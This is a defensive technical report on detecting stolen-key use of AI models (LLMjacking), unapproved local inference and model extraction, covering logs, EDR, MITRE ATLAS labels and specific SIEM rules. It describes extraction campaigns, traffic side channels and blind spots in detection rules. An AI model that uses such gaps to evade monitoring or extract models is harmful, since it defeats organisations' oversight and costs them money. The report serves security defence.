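# Detecting unauthorised inference and model extraction: logging and monitoring for endpoint security and security operations centres

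## The threats, the monitoring tools and who can see what

Inference means running a trained AI model on an input to get an output. Unauthorised inference is inference by someone who has no right to it, or on machines or accounts not approved for it. Model extraction is a related abuse in which an outsider collects a model's answers in bulk and trains a copy on them. Neither requires malware or a break-in to the machine that runs the model. The requests are well formed and the model answers them as usual, so most of the evidence is in usage records.

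### How a model call works

Most organisations use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind chatbots and coding assistants, as a service hosted on the provider's computers. The customer's software sends a request to the provider's application programming interface (API), the address where the service accepts requests from other programs. The request contains the name of a model, the input text (the prompt) and a key, a long string of characters that identifies the customer's account and works like a password. The provider checks the key, runs the model, returns the answer and counts the tokens, which are fragments of text averaging about three-quarters of a word in English. On large cloud platforms such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud identity with its own permissions can replace the key, and the charge appears on the general cloud bill.

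Providers charge by the token, usually more for output than for input. At an illustrative price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs $0.003 plus $0.0075, or about one cent. Anyone who has the account's key can make these requests, and the provider bills the account's owner.

An organisation that self-hosts a model obtains its weights, the file of numbers that training produced, and loads them into the memory of its own machine with a serving program such as Ollama or vLLM. Other programs can then send prompts to that machine. The organisation pays for hardware and electricity rather than per token, and requests may not need a key unless an administrator adds one. No provider keeps a record of the calls, so if the serving software writes no log, the only traces are those that any resource-intensive program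 leaves on a computer.

### What a security team has to work with

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that collects an organisation's security logs, investigates alerts and responds to incidents. Much of its data comes from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which runs on laptops and servers, records processes, files and connections, and can raise an alert or block an action. A security information and event management (SIEM) system stores these records with others from firewalls, sign-in systems and cloud accounts, so that analysts can search and correlate them. A conventional alert might combine three EDR records from one laptop, showing that an unfamiliar program started, read a file of saved passwords and connected to a server the company had never dealt with.

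A thief can use a stolen model key without triggering any of this. The requests can go straight to the provider from the thief's computer, which has no EDR agent reporting to the victim. That leaves the invocation log, which records who made each model call, when, to which model, with how many tokens and, if someone has enabled it, the text. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, pointed to companies that watch traditional security events closely but leave AI usage to IT or finance. Such a company may not notice the theft until the invoice arrives.

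### Three abuses

Inference with stolen credentials is called LLMjacking, after cryptojacking, the hijacking of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Sysdig, the cloud security firm that coined the term, also applies it to the use of model servers left open to the internet, where there is no credential to steal. Shivam, citing a report by the security firm CrowdStrike, describes a case from May 2026 in which an attacker gained control of a cloud identity through a long-term access key, raised its permissions and sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes, until the platform's rate limits held the traffic back. Many of the requests seemed to come from the attacker's own customers, which suggests that the attacker was reselling the access. CrowdStrike gave no figure for the bill, but at the one cent per request worked out above, the two minutes would have cost the victim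 about $2,100 if every request had succeeded. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) also mentions exhausted quotas and operational disruption. A quota is the limit a provider sets on an account's usage, and once a thief has used it up, the company's own applications stop getting answers.

Staff may run models on unapproved machines without meaning any harm. For example, an insurer might permit staff to use one hosted model under contract, but a claims analyst installs Ollama on a work laptop, downloads a free model of several gigabytes and feeds it customers' files. There is no leaked key or invoice to reveal this, and after the download the laptop need not send any traffic. The insurer now has personal data passing through a model that nobody vetted, with no record of the inputs or outputs. An intruder with access to a company server can set up the same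 thing on better hardware. OffSeq's *LLMjacking*, an entry on a threat-intelligence site, describes attackers who instead scan the internet for reachable servers already running Ollama, LM Studio and similar software, find out which models they offer and use them, often without executing code on the machine or gaining administrator rights.

Extraction goes through the front door. The extractor sends many chosen prompts, stores the answers and trains another model to reproduce them. One campaign that Google documented involved over 100,000 prompts aimed at the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it produces before an answer. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, puts that at 1 billion to 2.5 billion tokens, using a method of estimation from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. At the illustrative output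 price above, that many tokens would cost at most $15,000 to $37,500, which could pass for the account of a middling business customer. It is also about half as many prompts as the LLMjacking attacker sent in two minutes, so a rule that looks only for floods of requests would find the thief and could easily miss the extractor. (The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed against its Claude models were far larger, at over 16 million exchanges.)

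Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and much of it is legitimate. CNAS notes that OpenAI offers customers tools for doing it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, classes distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under a permissive licence. Adversarial distillation, according to the brief, often involves covert access and a breach of the developer's terms, but each of the methods it lists also has benign uses. A researcher who asks a model to grade a thousand essays and explain each mark may be running an experiment or building a training set, and the prompts can be identical. Whether the use is permitted depends on contracts, so an analyst has to check that outside the log.

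Extraction is also different from stealing the weights, which gives the thief the model itself. An attacker who extracts a model trains an imitation at their own expense and leaves the original file where it was. In one example of weight theft that MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) records, researchers from the firm Skyld recovered model files from the Google Photos app for Android, intercepting the encrypted ones as the app decrypted them. Access controls, encryption and the monitoring of file transfers defend against this kind of theft, but not against a customer who extracts the model by asking it questions.

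### Three positions

Which of these abuses a SOC should tackle in its first month depends on whether the organisation calls a model that someone else runs, hosts one on its own machines, or sells access to one.

| Position | Inference with stolen credentials | Inference on unapproved machines | Extraction through the interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls someone else's model | The main exposure, since the organisation pays. Records: cloud audit log, invocation log, billing data | Staff or intruders run local models outside the contract. Records: EDR data on processes, model files and graphics-processor use | A side risk: an extractor may use the organisation's stolen account as cover. Records: invocation log with text enabled |
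| Hosts its own model | Matters wherever the server accepts keys or is open to the network. Records: access log of the server or of the gateway in front of it | The main exposure, because suitable hardware is already in the building. Records: EDR data, list of approved servers, job records of the computing cluster | Matters if the organisation trained or adapted the model itself. Records: prompts and answers in the server's log |
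| Sells access to a model | Thieves use customers' keys, and disputed bills follow. Records: invocation logs for each key, sign-in data | An internal matter, on the seller's own computing cluster. Records: job records, EDR data | The main exposure, because the model is the product. Records: prompts, account and payment details, network addresses, compared across accounts |

Many organisations fit more than one row. A software company that builds a support chatbot on a hosted model both uses that model and, in effect, sells access to it. If an outsider sends extraction prompts to the chatbot, the model's developer will see the requests under the software company's key. If the developer closes the account, the company loses its service, and only its own logs could have shown who sent the prompts.

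### Four kinds of signal

CNAS sorts the evidence of extraction into four kinds, and the same sorting serves for stolen credentials.

- Prompt signals concern what the requester asks for and what the model returns, for instance a long run of requests for worked reasoning.
- Identity signals concern the account: its key, email address, payment method and age, and whether the person using the credentials owns them.
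- Network signals concern where a request comes from, such as an internet address that belongs to a home connection, or one in a different country from the registered account.
- Behavioural signals concern conduct over time, including request volume, the same template turning up in many accounts, and a quick move to each new model on its release.

Stolen credentials make identity signals misleading because the key is genuine, so the analyst has to rely on network and behavioural signals, such as a new address, an unusual choice of model or traffic at 3 a.m. Model extraction tends to show in the prompts and in similarities between accounts. These types of signal describe requests to a service, so they fit local inference poorly, where a model on a laptop may serve only the laptop's owner. In that case, the SOC depends on endpoint records of what the machine is doing.

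Nobody sees all four kinds everywhere. CNAS judges that a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI has near-total visibility of requests to its own API. When a customer reaches the same model through a cloud platform, the developer may see little or nothing. AWS, for example, promises its customers that it does not share their inputs and outputs with model providers. If an extractor spreads requests over three hosts, each host therefore sees only some of them.

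Relay services hide more because they pass on requests through their own accounts, so the host sees the relay's key and address instead of the user's. Some are ordinary businesses that save application developers from dealing with several providers. Others are grey-market resellers of unauthorised access, usually called "transfer stations". They mix an extractor's traffic with everyday coding and translation requests, which also makes the extractor's behaviour harder to distinguish. The prompt is the only thing a relay cannot withhold, because the model needs it to answer, but an extractor can word it to look harmless.

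A customer has a narrower view. On Bedrock, AWS's model service, the general audit log, CloudTrail, records each model call made with the customer's credentials. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* explains that capturing the text of prompts and answers requires a separate feature, model invocation logging, which the customer must configure. Without it, a customer can discover that someone used a stolen identity to make 200,000 calls and never learn what was in the prompts.

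### Where the abuses sit in MITRE ATLAS

SOCs commonly label their detection rules with numbers from a shared catalogue, so that teams and vendors can tell whether they mean the same attack. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, the catalogue for attacks on AI systems. These are the relevant entries in release 2026.07.

| ATLAS entry | What it covers | Which abuse it fits |
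|---|---|---|
| AML.T0012 Valid Accounts | Getting in with genuine credentials | Stolen credentials |
| AML.T0040 AI Model Inference API Access | Reaching a model through its interface | Stolen credentials; extraction |
| AML.T0048.000 Financial Harm | Monetary loss to the victim | The result of LLMjacking |
| AML.T0034 Cost Harvesting | Driving up usage in order to raise the victim's costs | Sabotage through the bill |
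| AML.T0024 Exfiltration via AI Inference API, with AML.T0024.002 Extract AI Model | Drawing private information, or a working copy of the model, out through queries | Extraction (the .002 entry) |
| AML.T0016.002 Generative AI | An attacker's acquisition of models, including local use with Ollama or vLLM | The nearest entry for unapproved machines |
| AML.T0025 Exfiltration via Cyber Means | Theft of files by conventional intrusion | Theft of weights |

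ATLAS fits unapproved machines least well, because it catalogues adversaries' techniques and the insurer's claims analyst is not an adversary. A SOC will probably want to use its own policy label for that case and keep AML.T0016.002 for intruders.

MITRE separates cost harvesting from resource hijacking by purpose. A hijacker wants the computing power, while a cost harvester wants the victim to bear the expense. MITRE therefore files its own LLMjacking case under Valid Accounts and Financial Harm, and rates Cost Harvesting "Feasible", the lowest of its three grades of maturity. But CrowdStrike reported Cost Harvesting as the most common technique it saw in the ATLAS category Impact between July 2025 and June 2026. Either the technique is now more established in practice than MITRE's rating reflects, or CrowdStrike applies the label more broadly than MITRE does; the published figures are not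 enough to tell which. An analyst looking at a sudden flood of calls will seldom know the motive, so it seems safer to label the alert with Valid Accounts and AI Model Inference API Access, which describe what happened, and to add Cost Harvesting only if the investigation finds reason to think the attacker meant to cause the expense.

MITRE is not entirely consistent in how it applies AML.T0040. The entry describes "legitimate access", and MITRE does not apply it to the LLMjacking case. Yet MITRE does apply it to Storm-2139, a group that used exposed customer credentials to reach Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Rules that search only for that ID will miss some similar incidents.

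Many SIEM rules already carry numbers from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer systems. AWS classifies abuse of Bedrock under its own extension of ATT&CK's Resource Hijacking technique (T1496). MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists new AI-focused techniques in version 20, released on 13 October 2026. A rule for stolen model credentials can carry labels from both catalogues, so analysts can search for it alongside cryptocurrency mining and other thefts of computing power.

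## What network and system-call monitoring can and cannot see

Most SOCs already run two kinds of monitoring that might catch unauthorised inference or model extraction, but each records only part of a model call. Network monitoring records which machines exchange data, when and how much. System-call monitoring records the requests that programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file, starting another program or sending data. EDR software gets much of its information from system-call monitoring.

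### One call across the network

Suppose a developer sends a prompt to a hosted model from an office computer. The computer looks up the provider's address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of hostnames. It then opens a connection, agrees on encryption under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects most web traffic, and uploads the prompt. In *MINT*, Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues (2026) recorded nearly 10,000 sessions and found four stages in a simple exchange: the handshake, the upload, a wait with almost no traffic while the model works, and the response.

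A firewall on the office network can log a connection's IP addresses, time, and bytes sent and received. It can usually log the hostname too, because in ordinary TLS the computer names the server it wants before encryption begins. The prompt, answer, model name and API key are all encrypted, so the log entry looks the same if a developer replaces the company's key with one stolen from a supplier.

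The hostname is strong evidence only where the company has banned the service outright. If some users are approved, they connect to it too, and a network record does not identify the program behind a connection. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, a study of how to find unapproved AI agents on Windows computers, point out that an unapproved script and an approved application therefore look alike when they call the same provider. The hostname may also be missing or uninformative. Many providers use content-delivery networks, so they share addresses with unrelated websites. Relay services can use any domain name, and a newer TLS option called Encrypted Client Hello hides the hostname, although DNS lookups and server addresses may still reveal it. The catalogue for Microsoft's network discovery tool lists more than 31,000 applications, but the tool cannot find one that is missing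 from it.

Network monitoring does not record calls that never cross the company's network, such as a thief's calls to a stolen model or calls to a model running on a laptop.

### How much data an extraction campaign moves

Model calls are small, unlike the large transfers that security teams often look for to detect data theft, such as the copying of a customer database. *Introducing Large Language Models as the Next Challenging Internet Traffic Source* (Koneva, García Navarro and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 7,593 bytes per question and answer when several models were each given 1,000 school mathematics questions. That is comparable to email or web browsing.

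Extractors ask for longer answers, but they can divide the work. The campaigns against Anthropic's models, with their 16 million exchanges, ran through about 24,000 accounts, according to the company's disclosure as quoted in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and arrived at 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. English text takes about four bytes per token, which gives these volumes:

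| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in total | 150 billion | 400 billion |
| Text in total, at 4 bytes per token | 0.6 terabytes | 1.6 terabytes |
| Text per exchange (16 million) | 38 kilobytes | 100 kilobytes |
| Text per account (24,000) | 25 megabytes | 67 megabytes |
| Text per account per day, if spread over 30 days | 0.8 megabytes | 2.2 megabytes |

The average account made about 670 requests in all, or 22 a day over an illustrative 30 days. These averages hide differences between accounts and campaigns. The largest campaign alone made over 13 million of the exchanges, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Even so, an average account would have to be many times busier before its traffic stood out by size.

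Network traffic can be much larger than the text it carries. Many services stream answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as the model produces it and wrapping each piece in formatting and identifiers. *NetEcho* (2025) measured about 264 bytes of wrapper per token group on one provider's API. If every token in the table had its own wrapper of that size, each account would have transferred about 1.7 to 4.5 gigabytes, roughly as much as an hour or two of high-definition video. That is an upper limit, because prompts are not streamed and an extractor can request each answer whole instead of streamed.

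The balance between uploads and downloads is also a weak sign of AI use. Ericsson's *GenAI data traffic today* (2025) put uploads at 26% of generative AI traffic on a mobile network, against a typical 10% for all traffic. But Nguyen and colleagues found that downloads can make up anything from 0% to 100% of the traffic, depending on content type and the stage of the exchange. A rule based on the average would miss many model calls and flag a good deal of other traffic.

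### Inferring topics from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides a message's contents but not its length. With the usual TLS ciphers, the encrypted message is longer than the original by a small constant. When a service streams an answer token by token, an observer can therefore record a sequence of message lengths and pauses, and different topics tend to produce different sequences.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much the sizes and timing of encrypted data reveal about a user's question to a model. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times, adding random extra spaces so that the provider would not return a stored answer. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and repeated the exercise on 28 models, recording only sizes and timing. They then trained three kinds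 of classifier to pick out the money-laundering questions, keeping 20 of the 100 wordings back for the test.

Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of target conversations that the classifier finds. A perfect classifier would score 100%, and random guessing would score about 50% here. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. Scores were lower on Amazon's and Google's models, at 71% to 84%.

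Monitoring a real network is harder because conversations about the target topic are rare. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a network with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they report finding 5% to 20% of the money-laundering conversations at 100% precision.

That figure is less certain than it looks. For several models, precision drops from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier has to find half of the targets, and a single false alarm seems to account for the drop. If the test included a fifth of the unrelated questions, about 2,340, one false alarm would be a rate of 4.27 per 10,000. With one target per 10,000 unrelated questions, a classifier that found half of the targets would then produce 0.5 correct alerts for every 4.27 false ones, a precision of 10.5%. A score of 100% would mean no false alarms in about 2,340 tries,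 which at 95% confidence cannot rule out a true rate of about 13 per 10,000. At that rate, a classifier that found 20% of the targets would produce 0.2 correct alerts for every 13 false ones, and fewer than 2% of its alerts would be right. McDonald and Bar Or also advise a conservative reading of the projection.

The results also predate the providers' countermeasures. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft deployed fixes between August and October 2025, and OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to streamed answers. In the study's test, this padding lowered the score on one model from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in groups of five, or mixing in dummy packets, had a similar effect on another model that was unusually hard to protect. Grouping worked much better on most of the other models.

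More recent work suggests that some of the signal is hard to remove. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) analysed 60,000 exchanges. They identified which of ten models had produced a stream, with 97.7% accuracy, and which of six kinds of prompt had caused it, with 76.7% accuracy (guessing would give 17%). However, they ran downloaded models on their own server, so the result does not show whether the commercial providers' fixes work. Every stream also came from one of the listed models and prompt types, whereas much of the traffic on a real network would not.

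For a SOC, the larger difficulty is that a prompt's topic does not show whether the use is permitted. Traffic analysis could perhaps help by showing that a server is running a different model from the approved one. Research is also moving closer to what a SOC needs. *ANT* (2026) provides 276,417 labelled traffic flows for training classifiers to audit AI agents, and the labels include risk. At present, though, a topic classifier is more useful to someone spying on a company's staff than to the company, which has better ways to find out what its staff ask.

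### Decrypting the traffic

TLS inspection is one way to read encrypted traffic to a model provider. The company places a proxy server between its staff and the internet. The proxy presents itself to the employee's computer as the model provider and to the provider as the customer, so it can read the traffic in plain text. This recovers the prompt, the answer, the name of the model and the API key. The key is especially useful because the proxy can compare it with a list of the company's own keys and flag any that isn't on it.

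Decrypting traffic at a proxy requires every managed computer to trust a certificate that the company controls, and it breaks programs that accept only the provider's own certificate. If the company inspects everything, the proxy also handles staff members' banking and medical traffic. The proxy's logs collect confidential prompts and working keys, which makes them worth stealing. The company can reduce these risks by storing a fingerprint of each key instead of the key itself and by decrypting only connections to known model services, but if it limits decryption, it misses relays with unfamiliar names. Inspection also doesn't cover models that run locally, or laptops outside the office unless they have their own proxy software.

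### One inference on a GPU server

An organisation that hosts its own model controls the machine and can watch much more closely. On Linux it can use eBPF, which runs small, restricted programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, whenever a chosen event occurs. *eBeeMetrics* (2026), a paper on an eBPF monitoring library, gives system calls, interrupts and network events as examples. On a server with an NVIDIA graphics processing unit (GPU), an inference looks roughly like this:

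1. The serving program starts. The kernel handles this, so a sensor can record the program's name, its command line and the program that launched it.
2. It opens the file of weights and maps it into memory. The sensor records the file's path, but the program can then read the contents as ordinary memory, without a system call for each read.
3. It opens the GPU's device file and makes a series of setup calls to the driver. One of them maps part of the GPU's control hardware into the program's own memory.
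4. It opens a network port and waits.
5. A prompt arrives, and the program reads it from the network with a system call.
6. NVIDIA's driver library, which runs inside the program, writes commands for the GPU into a memory buffer and puts an eight-byte entry in a queue to say where they are. Then it writes to a location called the doorbell, which tells the GPU to start. None of this requires a system call.
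7. The GPU does the work and writes a value to an agreed memory address when it has finished.
8. The program sends the answer over the network with another system call.

The first four steps happen once, when the server starts. After that, each new prompt adds little to the system-call record beyond some network reads and writes and the program's routine housekeeping. The computation itself, which uses nearly all of the electricity, leaves almost no trace in that record.

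NVIDIA chose this design because going through the kernel for every batch of work would slow the GPU down. Step 6 lies far outside normal monitoring. To observe it, Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, modified NVIDIA's kernel driver and set a hardware watchpoint, a processor feature that interrupts a program when it writes to a chosen address. Each time the program rang the doorbell, the watchpoint stopped it while their code copied the commands. They explain that checking the memory at intervals would miss some commands and catch others half-written.

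Yan and colleagues used their modified driver to study performance, and few companies would run one like it on a busy server. It also would not give a SOC the prompt, because the commands only tell the GPU to copy a block of data, run a calculation or signal completion. To recover the prompt, an analyst would still have to copy the data itself and work out how the program had arranged it.

*gpu_ext* (2025) extends eBPF to the GPU driver and the GPU itself, so monitoring tools can observe work inside the GPU. Its tools slowed a small language model's prompt processing by 3% to 14%, compared with 85% to 87% for NVBit, an existing tool. They measure, for example, delays in starting work and uneven loads between parts of the chip. A SOC could use these measurements to confirm that a supposedly idle server is busy, but they don't show what was requested.

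The prompt is easiest to capture at step 5. If a gateway has already removed the encryption, an eBPF program can copy the text as the server reads it. It can also attach to the serving program itself. Either method logs prompts, which raises storage and privacy questions. The server's own log would usually be a simpler source.

### Why permitted and forbidden prompts look alike

Canale and Soulis argue that monitoring behaviour alone cannot distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary script that behaves the same way. They separate a running program's behaviour, such as the processes it starts and the timing of its connections, from its identities, such as the name of the software and of the service it contacts. Two programs with the same behaviour but different identities are "behavioural twins". A detector that uses only behaviour must give both twins the same verdict, so it either misses the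 agent or wrongly flags the script.

Canale and Soulis tested this with simulated agents and with twins that ran the same commands but contacted a service with no AI. Two simple behavioural rules flagged every twin. A detector that also identified the remote service flagged none of them and still found every agent in most of its runs. The test was small and ran on one computer. They accept that a richer behavioural detector might do better, for example by recognising the timing of a streamed answer.

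Identifying the service does not help distinguish a permitted prompt from a forbidden one sent to the same model. Suppose the insurer runs an approved model for summarising claims. One employee asks it to summarise a 2,000-word claim, and another pastes in 2,000 words of a colleague's medical records, which the rules forbid. Both requests go to the same program on the same port and use the same weights and GPU. β and ι match in every way that matters, so no rule based on them can separate the two requests. A longer prompt would change the number of bytes and the running time, but permitted prompts also come in every length.

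With a managed cloud model, the customer can monitor even less. The provider owns the weights, the GPU and the operating system, so the customer cannot install an EDR agent where the model runs. The customer can still monitor the machine that calls the model, if it owns that machine.

### What the sensors still record

The existing sensors are still good at recording changes, such as a new program, file or network destination, and several of the abuses begin with such a change. On Windows, Microsoft's free logging tool Sysmon can record new processes, as well as network connections and DNS lookups together with the program that made them. The firewall does not record which program made a connection. Commercial EDR products collect records similar to Sysmon's.

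| Event | What a sensor can record | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| An employee downloads a model | Several gigabytes from a model library; a large new file | Whether there was a good reason |
| Someone starts a local model server | Program, user, command line, listening port | What people ask it |
| An intruder loads a model on a company server | Model file opened, GPU device opened, parent process | Who the end users are, if the intruder resells access |
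| An unfamiliar program reads a file of keys | Program, file, user, time | Whether anyone used the keys elsewhere |
| A script contacts a model provider for the first time | Program, hostname, time | The prompt, the model and the account it charged |

The claims analyst who installed Ollama would leave the first two of these records. The download is probably larger than all the text an average account in the extraction campaigns exchanged. But it happens only once, so a SOC that starts collecting these records a week later will have to look for the file and the running program instead.

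A record of key-file access can give the earliest warning of LLMjacking, since it may arrive before the thief makes any calls with the key. This works only if the thief takes the key from a monitored machine. If the thief copies it from a public code repository where a developer accidentally published it, no endpoint sensor will record the theft.

### The case for "AI detection and response"

Some security vendors cite these limits to argue that older tools are insufficient for monitoring AI, and several now sell "AI detection and response" (AIDR) products, which monitor prompts, answers and the actions of AI agents. The cloud security company Wiz argues that the AI layer is invisible to older tools because EDR has no operating system to run on in a managed cloud service, and because an agent manipulated by an attacker uses genuine credentials to make valid requests. CrowdStrike similarly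 argues that EDR can record traffic between an application and a model but cannot identify malicious prompts. Both companies sell AIDR, and CrowdStrike also sells EDR.

They are right about the meaning of prompts. But at least one major EDR product can now detect some shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without approval, although Wiz's comparison table lists this as something EDR cannot do. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint discovers AI agents on the computers it protects by recognising their running processes. Canale and Soulis report that Microsoft's administration console lists Ollama, ChatGPT Desktop and Claude Desktop, among others, as shadow AI. The feature was still in public preview and could block only one of the listed agents. It is meant to find software like the claims analyst's copy of Ollama, but it works from a list of known products, so it misses home-made scripts that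 call a model.

Wiz says that existing tools are "not obsolete" and sends its findings to the customer's SIEM. One of its product's main inputs is the invocation log, which customers can often switch on and send to a SIEM without buying anything new. The vendors' analysis may add something useful, such as recognising a manipulative prompt or working out which databases an agent could reach. Neither company's account of AIDR gives a detection rate or a false positive rate for this analysis, though CrowdStrike promises to reduce false positives dramatically.

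A buyer worried about stolen keys should also ask where the product reads prompts. A product that reads them at a gateway inside the company will, like the firewall, miss every call that a thief sends straight to the provider. To catch those calls, it needs the provider's records.

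## Extending endpoint agents to detect local inference

Endpoint agents are well suited to detecting local inference because the program, the model file and the processor are all on a machine the company controls. EDR software already records most of the relevant events, but the SOC has to specify which ones the company has approved, so it first needs an inventory of approved activity.

### Building the inventory

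Each entry in the inventory should name a machine or group of machines, an owner, the runtime (the program that loads a model's weights and answers prompts), the permitted models, the port and an expiry date. The insurer's list might allow vLLM on two servers, under one service account, with one model for summarising claims. A second list should name each approved program that calls a hosted model, along with the model's provider.

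To fill in the lists, the SOC can search a month of EDR records for the signs described below and ask the owner of each machine to explain what turns up. It makes sense to switch on alerts for everything else only after this step, because otherwise the data science team would probably set off most of them.

### Runtimes

Splunk's *From Discovery to Defense* explains that Ollama and LM Studio are easier-to-use wrappers around llama.cpp, a command-line engine. vLLM runs mostly on Linux servers with GPUs.

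Splunk's SIEM rule *Windows Local LLM Framework Execution* searches records of new processes for 11 program names, including ollama.exe. It also checks the command line, the parent process and the original name that a developer can embed in a program file, which may remain after the file is renamed. It then excludes 51 ordinary programs, such as browsers and Microsoft Office.

The rule needs work before anyone relies on it for alerts:

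- It matches any command line that contains a folder named "jan", after the Jan runtime. An employee whose Windows profile is C:\Users\jan would match with almost every program that starts from that folder.
- It matches the word "transformers", the name of a common Python library, wherever it appears in a command line.
- It lists "lmstudio.exe", whereas Splunk's separate rule for DNS lookups expects "lm studio.exe", with a space.
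- It omits llama-server.exe, llama.cpp's own server program, and will find it only if another part of the command line matches.

Splunk ships the rule disabled and classes it as a hunting search, which gives analysts results to review without raising alerts. This suits the inventory stage. For Linux servers, the SOC needs to write its own rule, because vLLM usually runs as a Python process and only the command line (for example, "vllm serve") identifies it.

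Splunk warns of false positives from approved developers and from applications that bundle a runtime, such as plug-ins for code editors. Bundled runtimes are harder to deal with because employees may not know they are installed.

### Model files

GGUF is llama.cpp's file format, and safetensors is a common format on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Splunk's *LLM Model File Creation* rule detects new files with either extension, llama.cpp's library files, and names containing "modelfile", the name of Ollama's configuration file. One of its exclusions is "Bentley.Civil", so civil-engineering software has presumably triggered the rule before.

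This rule could miss the model on the claims analyst's laptop because Ollama saves downloaded weights under names that begin with "sha256" and have no .gguf ending. The rule may catch the library files when Ollama is installed, but not the models downloaded afterwards. To detect those models, a SOC can also watch Ollama's model folder or check whether large new files begin with the four bytes "GGUF".

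File size is a weaker test. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025), a study of Ollama servers on the internet, found that about 21% of the running models were smaller than 1 gigabyte. A rule that checks only larger files could miss models like these.

Training jobs cause many of the false positives because they may save a new safetensors file every few minutes. Image editors and transcription tools also install model files. Alerting once for each new combination of machine and folder, instead of for each new file, would reduce repeat alerts.

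### Ports, and one rule line by line

Ollama uses port 11434 by default and vLLM uses port 8000, which developers also use for test websites, so an open port 8000 doesn't prove that vLLM is running. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026), an internet-scanning study, counts a server as exposed only if the application's reply and its list of models both confirm it. Checking only default ports also misses many servers, as over 25% of the Ollama servers that Censys found used a different port. EDR has an advantage over a network scan because it records which program opened the port.

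Elastic's *Ollama API Accessed from External Network* (2026) checks the program, the port and the caller's address together, using records from Elastic Defend, the company's EDR agent. Each run searches the last nine minutes of records, and a match must meet every condition below.

| Condition | What it keeps | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| `event.action == "connection_accepted"` | Connections that a program on the machine accepted | An open server that nobody has contacted yet |
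| `process.name in ("ollama", "ollama.exe")` | Connections to Ollama | vLLM, llama.cpp's server and renamed copies of Ollama |
| `destination.port == 11434` | Connections to the default port | Ollama on any other port |
| `source.ip != null` and `source.ip != "0.0.0.0"` | Records with a usable caller address | Connections for which the agent recorded no address |
| `not cidrmatch(source.ip, ...)` | Callers outside ten listed ranges of private, local and other special addresses | Colleagues and intruders on the internal network |

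Because the last condition excludes 127.0.0.1, the machine's own address, a server can also be open to the whole internet without causing an alert. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, a German article on open Ollama servers, warns that the examples in Ollama's documentation for nginx, ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel forward requests without requiring a login. If one of these programs runs on the same machine as Ollama, it passes on outside requests from 127.0.0.1.

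Elastic tags the rule as low-noise. It lists false positives from load balancers, internal networks with addresses outside the ten ranges, and legitimate remote access through a VPN or a proxy with a login.

The rule finds exposed servers, so it would miss the claims analyst's copy of Ollama, which accepts connections only from the laptop itself. To catch colleagues who share a model over the office network, a SOC could copy the rule, remove the port condition and exclude only the machine's own addresses. It would then have to exempt the approved servers in the inventory.

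Sigma, a format for rules that a SOC can convert for different SIEMs, seems to have less coverage of local models. CraftedSignal's *Detection of Local LLM Framework DNS Queries* (2026) provides a Sigma rule that uses Sysmon's DNS records to detect when Ollama, LM Studio or GPT4All looks up sites such as huggingface.co. Elastic's *Ollama DNS Query to Untrusted Domain* instead matches when Ollama looks up a domain outside a short approved list. Hugging Face is not on that list, so a harmless download from there would also match.

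### Model servers open to the internet

Ollama's local interface requires no login, and changing one setting makes it accept connections from other machines. Docker, a tool for running software in isolated containers, can also expose it by accident. Cornelißen points out that Ollama's own Docker example opens the port to other machines, and that blocking the port in ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, does not help because Docker routes traffic around ufw's rules.

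Cornelißen reports that the security firm Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026. The model lists on 4,209 of them (54.8%) showed signs of access by strangers. Of these, 1,817 had models downloaded from a bare IP address. Elastic's DNS rule would miss those downloads because they need no DNS lookup. Another 1,721 had models from free tunnels or throwaway model stores, and the rule could catch those downloads.

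An open server can also cost its owner money. On 79% of the servers, the list included at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. If the owner has signed in, a stranger could use those models on the owner's account. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it does not know how many servers were signed in.

Other counts vary widely because researchers measured different things, so together they don't show a trend. Censys found Ollama on 21,100 hosts in one day in September 2025, but only about 10,600 after it removed probable honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. About 1,500 of those 10,600 answered a test prompt. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with Censys, recorded 175,108 hosts over 293 days. Of these hosts, 36% appeared only once, and about 23,000 produced most of the activity. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) used the search engine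 Shodan to count over 25,000 servers in April 2026, compared with 1,139 in September 2025, though part of the rise came from better indexing.

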